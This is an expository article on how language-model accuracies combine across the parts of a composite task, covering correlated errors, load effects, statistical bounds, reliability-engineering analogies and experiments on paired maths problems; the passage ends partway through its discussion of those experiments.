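# When accuracies multiply across the parts of a task, and how correlated errors break the product rule in language-model evaluation

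## What it means for accuracies to multiply

The accuracy of a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is the share of test questions it answers correctly. Many tasks have several parts, and whoever relies on the result usually needs all of them to be right. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 80% of the time and an unrelated question 70% of the time. The usual estimate of how often it gets both right is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this example while developing a broader proposal that an ideal model's accuracy falls exponentially as problems need longer solutions.

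Under the product rule, the chance of getting every part right falls quickly as parts are added. A model that is right 95% of the time on each question gets all of ten questions right only about 60% of the time, and all of twenty about 36% of the time. When every part has the same accuracy p, the chance of getting all N parts right is p^N, or (1 − ε)^N, where ε = 1 − p is the error rate per part. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is at most e^(−εN), and very close to it when ε is small. The result therefore depends roughly on the expected number of errors, εN. For example, ten parts with a 5% error rate and fifty parts with a 1% error rate both give about 0.60. To have a 90% chance of getting all of ten parts right, a model needs about 99% accuracy on each.

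The product rule matters because many benchmarks give credit only for complete success. *ShellBench* (2026) tests agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps with tools, and counts a task as passed only if the agent meets every criterion. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) ranks models on professional spreadsheet work by the share of attempts that meet every criterion. Its 70 tasks have 791 criteria, or about eleven per task. By the product rule, a model that meets each of eleven criteria 95% of the time passes 57% of the time. With the same accuracy on each criterion, it would pass 95% of the time if all its failures fell in the same 5% of attempts.

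### From the chain rule to a product

Call each separately gradable part of a task a subquestion, whether it is a question, an instruction or a step. A composite prompt is a single prompt that contains two or more of them. The joint accuracy is how often the model gets every subquestion right in the same run, and one identity for it holds whatever the task and whatever the model:

P(all right) = P(1 right) × P(2 right | 1 right) × … × P(N right | 1 to N−1 all right)

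This formula is the chain rule of probability, where the vertical bar means "given that". It assumes nothing about the model, so it can't forecast accuracy on the combined task. Its factors are probabilities within that task, and nobody knows them before running it.

Two assumptions turn the product of conditional probabilities into something one can calculate in advance. The first is that errors are statistically independent, so the chance of getting subquestion 2 right is the same whether or not the model got subquestion 1 right, and likewise for later subquestions. Each conditional probability can then be replaced with the subquestion's accuracy in combination, which is how often the model gets it right inside the composite prompt, whatever happens to the others. The second assumption is that the model answers each subquestion as reliably inside the composite prompt as it does alone. Accuracy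 in combination can then be replaced with standalone accuracy, which is how often the model gets the same subquestion right when it is asked by itself. Liu and colleagues rightly list the two assumptions separately in their proof of the product form, since either can fail while the other holds.

With three or more subquestions, the product rule requires the whole set to be independent, which pairwise independence does not guarantee. Suppose a model gets A and B right half the time each, independently, and gets C right exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of the three are independent, but the model gets all three right in 25% of runs, while the product of the accuracies is 12.5%. The example is contrived, but it shows that p^N can fail even when every pairwise correlation is zero.

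Both of these also assume that success requires every part to be right. That is true by definition for the ten exam questions, but it may not be true for an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps, but it calls p^N "only a baseline". An agent can make a mistake, notice it and still finish the job. Dependence between steps can also push the chance of an error-free run well above or below p^N.

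### Unrelated questions and unrelated errors

Writers on this subject use "independent" in two senses, one of which concerns the content of the questions. In this sense, Zhang and colleagues define two questions as independent when their complexities add, meaning that the shortest solution to the pair is as long as the two separate shortest solutions combined, so work on one question saves no work on the other. Since nobody can calculate shortest solutions in practice, they instead use questions that share no mathematical concepts, which they get by drawing the two questions from different subjects, such as algebra and geometry.

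A model's errors on questions A and B are statistically independent if knowing that it got A wrong in a run doesn't change the probability that it got B wrong in that run. Zhang and colleagues infer that accuracies multiply from the fact that the questions have separate content, but separate content is not enough to establish that the errors are independent. A model can get both a geometry problem and a probability problem wrong for the same reason, even if the problems share no concepts, because it misread the instructions for the whole prompt or wrote both answers in a form that the grading program could not find.

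Liu and colleagues, who use pairs of the same kind, concede that choosing different subjects establishes neither independence nor equal success rates across the two kinds of prompt. They write that shared formatting, hidden correlations or a question's position in the prompt could undermine these assumptions. The token limit in their set-up could also link the two results, regardless of the problems' subjects. Each composite run had a single limit of 10,240 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for both answers, so a run that used most of them on the first problem had little left for the second. If long answers tend to be careful and correct, success on one problem will tend to accompany failure on the other, but if long answers mostly come from failed attempts, the failures will tend to occur together.

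Similar content doesn't imply correlated errors either. Two long multiplications have almost the same content, but a model's errors on them could be independent if its arithmetic slips are random.

### A worked example

The two conditions are easiest to tell apart with numbers, so take an invented case. A model has a standalone accuracy of 0.90 on question A and 0.80 on question B. The product prediction from standalone accuracies is 0.72. Someone now puts A and B in one prompt, runs it many times, and gets these shares of runs:

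| | B right | B wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| A wrong | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The table shows that the model's errors on the two questions are positively correlated, even though its joint accuracy of 0.63 is well below 0.72. When the model gets A right, it gets B right in 0.63 / 0.85 = 74% of cases. When it gets A wrong, it gets B right in only 0.07 / 0.15 = 47%.

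The shortfall comes from the totals. Inside the composite prompt the model's accuracy on A is 0.85 instead of 0.90, and on B it is 0.70 instead of 0.80. This change from standalone accuracy to accuracy in combination is the load effect. The product of the accuracies in combination is 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595, and joint accuracy is above that. The departure of joint accuracy from this second product is the dependence, which here is positive. As ratios, the two pieces multiply back to the whole:

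0.63 / 0.72 = (0.595 / 0.72) × (0.63 / 0.595)

0.875 ≈ 0.826 × 1.059

So the load effect reduced the predicted joint accuracy by about 17%, and positive dependence raised what remained by about 6%. The load effect is the product of 0.944 for question A and 0.875 for question B, so asking the questions together lowered accuracy more on B. For a single attempt, the ratio on the left is what Liu and colleagues write as σ, where σ = 1 means that accuracies multiply exactly.

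Another common measure of dependence is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two right-or-wrong outcomes. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for independence:

phi = (0.63 − 0.595) / √(0.85 × 0.15 × 0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 0.21

That is a modest positive correlation, in a case where joint accuracy fell nine points below the prediction.

A study that reports only standalone accuracies and joint accuracy gives enough information to calculate the 0.875, but not to separate the load effect from the effect of dependence. In this example, the joint accuracy is low enough to prove that some load effect exists. If the model still missed the two questions 10% and 20% of the time, at most 30% of runs could contain an error, so joint accuracy would be at least 0.70. A joint accuracy of 0.71 would not have proved a load effect, because it could result from unchanged accuracies with slightly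 negative dependence or from a large load effect with strong positive dependence. Telling these cases apart requires grading A and B separately within the composite prompt and recording which answers were correct in each run.

### All-or-nothing and average scoring

Joint accuracy is an all-or-nothing score. The main alternative is the average share of subquestions that the model gets right. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gives models several instructions for one piece of work and reports both prompt-level accuracy (all instructions satisfied) and instruction-level accuracy (the success rate on individual instructions). As the number of instructions rises, prompt-level accuracy keeps falling while instruction-level accuracy stays fairly steady. The product rule predicts the same pattern, since p^N falls as N rises even if p is constant. A drop in the all-or-nothing score is therefore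 not, on its own, evidence that a model has trouble handling several things at once.

Average scores have the opposite weakness, because dependence between the parts does not affect them. In the table above, the average is (0.85 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.775, and changing the four cells would not change it as long as the row and column totals stayed the same.

On any one prompt, the average score cannot be lower than the all-or-nothing score, but across a whole benchmark it can be. *IFHierBench* (2026), which tests instructions nested inside other instructions, reports 24.1% at the instruction level and 33.2% at the prompt level for Gemini-3-Flash. This can happen when the average pools all instructions from all prompts, which gives more weight to prompts with many instructions, and the model succeeds mainly on those with few. Raising such a pooled average to the power N would give a poor prediction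 even if errors were independent.

Whether pass-or-fail scoring or partial credit is better depends on how much a partly right result is worth. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of office and professional work, gives zero if any mandatory criterion fails, on the grounds that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it is written. If all the mandatory criteria pass, the score starts at 0.40 and rises with the optional ones. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, argues for partial credit. Four of its models earn full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so a pass-or-fail score would put them all within three percentage points of each other. It adds up weighted criteria, but caps the total (at 0.60, for example) when an essential property is missing and gives zero for certain failures. Both benchmarks thus combine pass-or-fail scoring with partial credit.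 In KWBench, the product rule applies to the chance of passing all the mandatory criteria, not directly to the final score.

The product rule also suits criteria on a grading list less well than it suits separate questions. In 39 of its 70 tasks, *GDP.xlsx* has one criterion that requires every item in some set and another that forbids any item outside it. An answer that lists far too many items satisfies the first and fails the second. Neither criterion has a standalone accuracy, because nobody can ask a model to leave out wrong items without also asking it for the right ones. One can still multiply the accuracies measured on the combined task and look for dependence, but without standalone accuracies there is no baseline for measuring a load effect.

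The grader's accuracy can also multiply across criteria. *ShellBench* uses a model to judge each criterion separately, and a single ambiguous verdict keeps a run from passing, even if no criterion failed. Suppose the judge wrongly withholds a pass on 1% of criteria, independently. Then a flawless attempt at an eleven-criterion task would fail about 10% of the time.

### Where the chance comes from

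"Right 80% of the time" can mean that a model answers one question correctly in 80% of repeated attempts, since models usually pick their words partly at random. It can also mean that the model answers 80% of questions correctly when many are drawn from a larger set and each is asked once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between repeated attempts at the same question prediction noise and the variation from drawing questions data noise, and shows that the two add up to the total variance.

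Variation between runs and variation between questions can differ greatly in size. For example, a model might give the same answer to a question every time and get half of a large stock of questions right. Its accuracy on any given question would be 0 or 1 over repeated runs, but its accuracy over random draws of questions would be 0.5. Wang calculates that its score on a random sample of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 5 questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work on evaluation statistics at the US standards agency, gives a real example. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of problems, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table problems varied less from run to run and more from question to question than results on the logic problems. NIST advises evaluators to state whether they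 mean accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population those questions represent.

Whether joint accuracy shows any dependence can depend on whether we repeat a single pair of questions or pool many pairs. Suppose a benchmark consists of pairs of questions, and a model has an accuracy of 0.9 on both questions in half the pairs and 0.5 on both in the other half. There is no load effect, and the model's errors are independent whenever it repeats a given pair. Joint accuracy is then 0.81 on the easy pairs and 0.25 on the hard ones, or 0.53 overall. The average accuracy is 0.7, so the product rule would give 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Someone who repeats a single pair will correctly find no dependence, while someone who pools the whole benchmark will correctly find positive dependence, because the benchmark pairs questions of similar difficulty. If its designers had matched easy and hard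 questions at random, the same model's pooled joint accuracy would have been 0.49 on average.

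## How correlated errors change the chance that every answer is right

If the accuracy on each subquestion is fixed, joint accuracy depends only on how the errors are distributed across runs. With two subquestions, the phi coefficient fully describes this distribution, and a short derivation converts it into percentage points of joint accuracy.

### Two answers

Let X be 1 in runs where the model gets question A right and 0 in all others, let Y do the same for question B, and let p1 and p2 be the two accuracies in combination. XY is 1 only when both answers are right, so its average is the joint accuracy. The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their separate averages, which gives

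P(both right) = p1p2 + Cov(X, Y)

A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and a correlation is the covariance over the product of the two standard deviations. Hence

P(both right) = p1p2 + phi × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

For accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, the square root is about 0.183, so every 0.1 of phi moves joint accuracy 1.8 percentage points away from 0.56. The effect is largest when accuracies are near one half and is close to zero when they are near 1. When both accuracies are 0.99, a phi of 0.5 adds only about half a percentage point.

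A modest phi can hide a load effect. If a model has a standalone accuracy of 0.80 on each of two questions, the predicted joint accuracy is the product, 0.64. In the composite prompt, its accuracy on each question drops to 0.78, and the product of these accuracies is 0.608. With a phi of 0.18, however, joint accuracy is about 0.64. The joint score matches the prediction even though both conditions for the product rule have failed.

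Phi cannot take just any value between −1 and 1 once the accuracies are fixed. With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, the model can't get both questions right more often than it gets the harder one right, so joint accuracy is at most 0.7. It misses A in 20% of runs and B in 30%, so at most half of all runs contain an error, and joint accuracy is at least 0.5. In general,

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ P(both right) ≤ min(p1, p2)

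These are the Fréchet bounds, and here they limit phi to between −0.33 and 0.76. The bounds also apply to shared failures, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses them to judge how often two language models err on the same question.

The joint accuracy on N parts is at most the accuracy on the hardest part and at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates, or zero if that is negative. Ten parts at 95% each can have a joint accuracy anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, and the product is 0.60. At 99% each, the range is 0.90 to 0.99 and the product is 0.904, close to the lower bound. Rare independent errors seldom occur in the same run, so eliminating the overlap lowers joint accuracy only slightly, while concentrating the errors in the same few runs can prevent most of the failures.

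### Why it helps when errors coincide

The formula implies that, at fixed accuracies, positively correlated errors make complete success more likely. Many people expect the opposite because correlated failures are dangerous in systems with backups. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) compares the two situations for a pair of beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If a task fails when either belief is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time when the errors always coincide. If it fails only when both are wrong, the figures are 4% and 20%.

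Each belief is still wrong as often as before, so for every run that gains a second error, another must lose its only error. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the first run had already failed and the second now passes, so the score rises. With a backup, a run fails only if it has two errors, so the same exchange adds a failure.

Reliability engineers call a system that needs every component a series system, and one that needs only one component a parallel system. Shared errors make a series system more likely to succeed and a parallel system less likely to, and a real task can contain both. Beaumaster and Schrater tested such a task in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must work out what their teammates' hints mean. In the version with one life, a single misreading can end the game, as in a series system, but several players can also cover for one another's misreadings, as in a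 parallel system. Before the test, they predicted that shared errors would help on balance in that version, but the benefit and the harm cancelled out.

The restriction to fixed accuracies matters because whatever makes errors coincide often causes additional errors too. A model that answers each of ten questions correctly 90% of the time, independently, has a joint accuracy of 0.349. If it also misreads the whole prompt in 10% of runs and gets everything wrong in those runs, its accuracy on each question falls to 0.81, and the product of those accuracies is 0.122. Its joint accuracy is 0.9 × 0.349 = 0.314. The misreading therefore lowers joint accuracy even though it makes the errors strongly positively dependent, but by less than the same number of errors would if they were scattered independently across the runs.

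### A shared cause

The misreading is an extreme case of a more general statistical model. Let θ be the language model's accuracy on every part in a given run, and let θ vary from run to run because of something the parts share, such as a hard document. Once θ is fixed, errors are independent, so the chance of getting all n parts right in that run is θ^n. Joint accuracy is the average of θ^n over runs, and accuracy on any one part is the average of θ.

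For n of 2 or more, the curve θ^n bends upward, and the average of an upward-bending function is at least the function of the average (Jensen's inequality). So

average of θ^n ≥ (average of θ)^n

with equality only when θ does not vary. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the same inequality to failures in repeated attempts at one question, where it makes at least one success less likely than independence would.

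In this model, the correlation between any two parts is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average of θ. A variance can't be negative, so the correlation can't be either. Bay and Yearick derive the model by assuming that the order of the attempts doesn't matter and that one could always add more. This is reasonable for repeated attempts, since anyone can ask the same question again, but much less so for ten questions under one length limit, where an eleventh would leave less room for the others. Applying the model to a composite prompt therefore assumes that the correlation between parts isn't negative, which is one of the things an experiment should test.

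To get numbers, one needs a distribution for θ. The usual choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, which makes the number of correct answers follow what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. Its mean accuracy is α/(α + β) and its phi is 1/(α + β + 1). *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the reverse formulas:

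α = p(1 − phi)/phi and β = (1 − p)(1 − phi)/phi

A mean accuracy of 0.8 with a phi of 1/6 gives Beta(4,1). Under this distribution, θ is above 0.9 in about 34% of runs and below 0.5 in about 6%. The chance of getting all n parts right is

4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × … × (n + 3)/(n + 4) = 4/(n + 4)

For five parts this is 0.444, against 0.328 under independence, and for ten it is 0.286 against 0.107.

By the chain rule, each fraction in that product is the chance of getting one part right given that all the earlier parts were right. The chance is 80% for the first part and 13/14, or 93%, for the tenth part after nine correct answers. It rises because a run with nine correct answers is probably one in which θ was high from the start, not because the model improved during the run.

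The two curves also have different shapes. Under independence, each additional part multiplies joint accuracy by 0.8, so all twenty parts would be correct only 1.2% of the time. Under Beta(4,1), the chance is 16.7%, and joint accuracy falls roughly as 4/n for large n. Bay and Yearick derive the corresponding power law for the chance that every attempt fails. A forecast based on p^n can therefore be badly wrong at twenty parts even if it was only slightly wrong at two.

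### Pairwise correlations are not enough

With three parts, the same algebra produces an extra term. Writing D for the difference between each outcome and its average,

P(all three right) = p1p2p3 + p1Cov(2,3) + p2Cov(1,3) + p3Cov(1,2) + average of D1D2D3

Pairwise correlations don't determine the last term. In the earlier example, where the model got C right exactly when A and B were both right or both wrong, all the covariances were zero and this term was 0.125, which doubled the joint accuracy. If the model instead gets C right exactly when just one of A and B is right, every pair is still independent, but the model never gets all three right.

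Real errors are unlikely to follow such a pattern. A more practical problem is that different shared causes can produce the same accuracy and phi but very different joint accuracies. In every row of this table, accuracy on each part is 0.8. Phi is zero in the first row and 1/6 in the other three.

| How accuracy varies between runs | Both of 2 right | All of 5 right | All of 10 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
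| It does not vary | 0.640 | 0.328 | 0.107 |
| Everything is wrong in 4% of runs; otherwise 0.833 per part | 0.667 | 0.386 | 0.155 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.286 |
| Everything is right in 40% of runs; otherwise 0.667 per part | 0.667 | 0.479 | 0.410 |

Occasional runs in which the model gets every part wrong raise the chance that every answer is right only slightly, because they account for only a few of the errors. A large group of flawless runs raises it much more. These three cases can't be distinguished using results on pairs, so an experiment with two questions per prompt can't establish what happens with ten. For that, a study has to report how many parts the model got right in each run, not only the averages.

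### Questions of varied difficulty

Variation in difficulty raises joint accuracy only if the parts of a task tend to be easy or hard together. Suppose a model always answers half the questions in a large benchmark correctly, answers the other half correctly 60% of the time, and makes independent errors. Its average accuracy is 80%, so the product rule gives a 64% chance that it gets both questions in a pair right. That is correct for random pairs, but the chance is 68% if the questions in each pair are equally difficult and 60% if every pair contains one easy and one hard question.

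The grouping matters far more with ten questions. The chance that every answer is right is 0.107 for random sets, 0.503 for sets of uniform difficulty, and 0.078 for sets of five easy and five hard questions.

For a fixed list of questions with independent errors, joint accuracy is the product of the separate accuracies. A common mistake is to raise the average accuracy to the power n, where n is the number of questions. This overpredicts joint accuracy whenever the separate accuracies differ, and someone who does it may mistake the shortfall for interference between the questions.

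### Local independence in the theory of tests

Psychologists and educational researchers faced the same issue in exams long before language models existed. Item response theory, their standard way of modelling test results, treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the person's ability and on features of the question. Its central assumption is local independence, which *Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices* defines to mean that a person's answers to different questions are statistically independent given that person's ability.

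Correct answers are still correlated across a whole class, because able students tend to do better on every question. But the product rule holds for one student of known ability. A single language model with fixed settings is roughly like that student, so local independence means that its chance of getting every answer right is the product of its accuracies on the individual questions.

Pooling many models' results on a leaderboard can therefore mislead in the same way as pooling easy and hard pairs. If half the models answer each of two questions correctly 90% of the time, the other half do so 50% of the time, and each model's errors on the two questions are independent, phi is 0.19 across the pooled results but zero for each model.

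Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, prove a much more general version of the shared-cause result. They assume that answers are independent once a single hidden variable is fixed, and that a higher value of this variable never makes any answer less likely to be right. The answers must then show a strong form of positive dependence, even if the variable affects some parts more than others or doesn't follow a beta distribution. A clearly negative correlation between two parts is therefore evidence that no single variable of this kind explains the results.

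The known violations of local independence have close counterparts in composite prompts. *Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices* mentions questions with similar content, an alternative strategy that works on only some questions, learning during the test, and time limits, which cause a student who does not reach one question to fail all those after it. A token limit can likewise cause a model to fail the last few questions in a prompt.

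Some of these correlations have turned out to be small for people. *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* examines a language test whose questions are successive turns in one conversation, with feedback after each answer, which could make the answers strongly dependent. Over 7,681 pairs of questions, the correlation left after controlling for total score averaged 0.13, and only 3.6% of pairs exceeded 0.3. If phi were 0.13 for two answers that are each right 80% of the time, the chance that both are right would rise only from 0.64 under independence to 0.66. The same correlation can matter much more when there are many answers. For ten answers, a beta-binomial with that phi gives about a 0.25 chance that all are right, more than twice the 0.107 under independence.

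### Common causes in reliability engineering

Engineers also multiply the reliabilities of components. Saxena and Rao (2018), in *Degradation Analysis of Probabilistic Parallel Choice Systems*, give the standard formula for a series system as the product of its components' chances of working. They explicitly assume that the components work or fail independently. That assumption is false when one event, such as a power cut, can disable several components together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) adapts this measure to AI reviewers.

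Suppose a series system has ten components that each fail 5% of the time, and one fifth of each component's failures come from an event that disables all ten. The event occurs 1% of the time, and otherwise each component works independently with probability 0.95/0.99. All ten then work 0.99 × (0.95/0.99)^10 = 65.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% if all failures were independent. But the common cause also makes any given pair of components fail together 1.16% of the time instead of 0.25%. Common causes have a bad reputation because engineers add spare components to prevent such joint failures.

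Errors can have a common cause even without a broken part or shared software. Beaumaster and Schrater draw on older work about programs that teams wrote independently to do the same job. The programs tended to fail together because some inputs were hard for all of them.

A general theorem came out of this field as well. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, call a set of variables associated if any two quantities that never decrease as the variables rise have a covariance of zero or more. For associated right-or-wrong outcomes they prove

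P(all right) ≥ p1 × p2 × … × pN

and the same inequality for the chance that all are wrong. For two outcomes a covariance of zero or more is enough to make them associated, but for three or more the condition is stronger than a list of pairwise correlations.

Association can be checked without measuring anything. Esary and colleagues show that independent variables are associated, and so are any quantities that never fall as those variables rise. If the clarity of the document, the model's grasp of the instructions and the luck of its word choices vary independently, and improving any of them never turns a right answer into a wrong one, then the answers are associated and the product of their accuracies is a lower bound on the chance that all are right. The argument does not require a single difficulty level. Engineers use such bounds as cautious estimates of a system's reliability. An evaluator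 can do the same with accuracies measured when the model does the parts together, but not with accuracies measured on each part alone, because a load effect can push joint accuracy below their product.

The same paper covers sequences in which a device fails, recovers and perhaps fails again. The device's states at successive checks are associated if a working device is at least as likely as a broken one to be working at the next check. An agent whose mistakes make its next step harder fits this description. Suppose it gets a step right 95% of the time after a correct step and 50% of the time after a wrong one. Over a long task, it gets 90.9% of steps right. Raising that average to the tenth power gives 0.386, but from a typical point in the task, the chance of getting the next ten steps right is 0.909 × 0.95^9 = 0.573. Errors that lead to more errors reduce average accuracy, but they also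 cluster, so multiplying the average underestimates the chance of a run without errors.

### How errors can avoid each other

Negative dependence arises most naturally when the parts compete for something in fixed supply, so that more for one part leaves less for the rest. In *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983) define negative association, a counterpart to association under which the chance that all parts succeed is at most the product of their separate chances. Their examples include several ways of dividing a fixed total and sampling from a finite set without replacement.

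A length limit can push joint accuracy below the product of the separate accuracies. Suppose a model uses most of its tokens on question A in half of all runs and on question B in the other half. It answers that question correctly every time and the other one 60% of the time. Accuracy on each question is then 0.8, but joint accuracy is 0.60, below the product of 0.64. With a milder split, where the accuracies are 0.9 and 0.7, joint accuracy is 0.63. Uneven effort lowers joint accuracy by only one to four percentage points in these examples. If a shortage of tokens causes a larger drop, that is probably a load effect, in which the shortage lowers accuracy on the individual questions.

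Attention could be another fixed supply. In the transformer design behind most language models, each attention head distributes weights over the preceding text, and those weights add up to 1, so more weight on one question leaves less for everything else at that point. This could plausibly cause negative dependence, but that isn't established, because a model has many heads and doesn't use them all for the same thing. Competition for attention could also lower accuracy on every question by the same amount in every run, which would be a load effect without dependence.

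A shared cause can also help with one part of a task and hurt with another, even when the parts don't draw on a shared supply. *GDP.xlsx* pairs a criterion for completeness with one against extras. A tendency to write long lists helps with the first and hurts with the second, so the monotonicity that Holland and Rosenbaum require is missing.

Drawing questions without replacement has an effect too small to notice. If a designer randomly splits the 500 questions in the easy-and-hard example into 250 pairs, an easy question used in one pair can't appear in another. This lowers the chance that both answers in a pair are right by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

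Strong negative dependence is also impossible among many parts. For n parts with the same accuracy and the same phi between every pair, Bay and Yearick's formula for the variance of the number of correct answers contains the factor 1 + (n − 1) × phi. A variance cannot be negative, so phi must be at least −1/(n − 1). This lower limit is −1 for two parts but about −0.11 for ten, while the number of parts does not limit positive correlations.

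One mechanism can produce both positive and negative correlations in the same prompt. For example, a model might answer three questions in order under a length limit. In half the runs, its first answer is long, is right 90% of the time, and leaves no room for the other two, so both are wrong. In the other half, the first answer is short and right 70% of the time, and the model gets each of the others right 90% of the time. Across all runs, accuracy is 0.80 on the first question and 0.45 on each of the others. The first answer is negatively correlated with each later answer because a long first answer is more likely to be right but prevents the model from answering the other questions. The later two are so strongly correlated with each other that the overall dependence is still positive, with a joint accuracy of 0.284 against a product of 0.162.

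### Which sign to expect

| Condition | Expected dependence |
| --- | --- |
| Something varies between runs and makes every part easier or harder | Positive |
| A wrong step makes the next step more likely to be wrong | Positive |
| One overlong answer cuts off several later ones | Positive among the later answers |
| Each prompt contains parts of similar difficulty, and the results are pooled over prompts | Positive |
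| Parts compete for a fixed total, and each does better with a larger share | Negative |
| A habit that helps with one part hurts another | Negative |
| Each prompt mixes easy and hard parts in the same proportion, and the results are pooled over prompts | Negative |
| Difficulty varies, but parts are combined at random and slips are unrelated | None |

Several of these conditions can hold at once, and mathematics alone cannot determine which dominates for a particular model and prompt. None of the theorems involves standalone accuracy. They all compare joint accuracy with the product of accuracies in combination, so they put no limit on how much a model's accuracy may fall when one prompt contains several questions.

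Measuring dependence also takes a lot of data. If two answers each have an accuracy of 0.8, a phi of 0.1 raises their joint accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, but the joint accuracy measured from 250 independent runs has a standard error of about 3 points. Grading each answer separately allows a direct estimate of phi, but with 250 runs its standard error is still about 0.06. An experimenter needs roughly 800 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a phi of 0.1 at the 5% significance level.

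## Experiments with pairs of unrelated maths problems

The simplest test of the product rule puts two unrelated questions in one prompt and compares joint accuracy with the product of the standalone accuracies. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on 250 pairs of maths problems, and Liu and colleagues later used the same pairs. Neither team reports models' accuracy on each problem within the combined prompt, so their results can't separate a load effect from dependence between errors. At best, they can show the size and direction of the total gap.

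### The accuracy law

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment to test a broader claim, which they call the accuracy law. It concerns reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. For an ideal model of this kind, the accuracy on a question x should be

A(x) = exp(−λ × κ(x))

Here κ(x) is the complexity of the question, meaning the number of elementary steps in its shortest valid solution, and λ is a constant for the model. A model with 90% accuracy at complexity 100 would have 81% at 200 and 35% at 1,000. The reasoning is the same as for p^N, with elementary steps as the parts.

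They derive the law from two properties. Monotonicity means that accuracy never rises with complexity. Multiplicativity means that accuracies multiply for independent questions, which they define as questions whose complexities add.

1. By monotonicity, two questions of equal complexity must have equal accuracy, so accuracy depends on complexity alone. Let g(u) be minus the logarithm of accuracy at complexity u.
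2. Combine m independent questions that each have complexity u. The combination has complexity mu, and its accuracy is the single accuracy to the power m, so g(mu) = m × g(u).
3. For two complexities u and v, let w be their least common multiple. Then g(w) equals both (w/u) × g(u) and (w/v) × g(v), so g(u)/u = g(v)/v.
4. The ratio g(u)/u is therefore the same at every complexity. Calling it λ gives g(u) = λu, which is the law.

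The derivation is valid, but its assumptions are strong. Step 1 rules out a model that does better on algebra problems than on geometry problems whose shortest solutions are the same length. Step 2 requires an unlimited supply of mutually independent questions at every complexity, which is hard to reconcile with the practical test for independence, that questions share no concepts. Most importantly, the proof assumes that accuracies multiply, so it gives no reason to think that they do.

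If the law holds, accuracies must multiply whenever complexities add, because exp(−λ(κ1 + κ2)) is the product of the two separate accuracies. Researchers can test this on pairs of problems without calculating κ.

It is less clear whether a failed test would count against the law or the model. Zhang and colleagues treat departures from the law as shortcomings of the models, because the law describes an optimal model. This is an odd standard for joint accuracy, since a model with no load effect exceeds the product rule's prediction when its errors tend to fall on the same pairs.

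Another experiment tested monotonicity, using 40 seed questions that repeat an operation between 1 and 30 times. Log accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose, with overall rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.98. This supports monotonicity but not the exponential form, because a rank correlation only measures how consistently accuracy falls. The correlation would be just as strong if accuracy followed the slower 4/(n + 4) curve that a shared cause can produce.

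### The test on 250 pairs

Zhang and colleagues randomly paired problems from different subjects in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems labelled by subject, using each problem once. They put both problems in one prompt and asked the model to answer them in order. Each of eleven models made eight attempts at every problem alone and eight at every pair, with a limit of 20,480 tokens per attempt.

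Since logarithms turn products into sums, the product rule predicts that the log accuracy on a pair equals the sum of the two standalone log accuracies. They measure the departure from this prediction as

deviation = Σ |log A(pair) − (log A(1) + log A(2))| / Σ |log A(1) + log A(2)|

where both sums run over the 250 pairs. A model that obeyed the rule exactly on every pair would score 0.

| Model | Deviation of log accuracy |
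| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 2.368 |
| Sky-T1-32B | 1.900 |
| Qwen3-80B-Next | 1.487 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 1.310 |
| Nemotron-14B | 1.188 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 1.170 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.818 |
| AdaptThink-7B | 0.791 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.732 |
| Thinkless-1.5B | 0.694 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.490 |

The DeepSeek models here are small and were trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these figures that current models do not satisfy the multiplicative property, and note that larger models do no better than small ones.

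### Why the deviations are hard to interpret

Because the formula takes an absolute value, the deviation doesn't show whether the actual joint accuracy is above or below the prediction. Suppose a model has a standalone accuracy of 0.8 on both problems in every pair, so the predicted joint accuracy is 0.64. The deviation is 0.5 if its actual joint accuracy is 0.512, and also 0.5 if its errors always coincide and its joint accuracy is 0.80.

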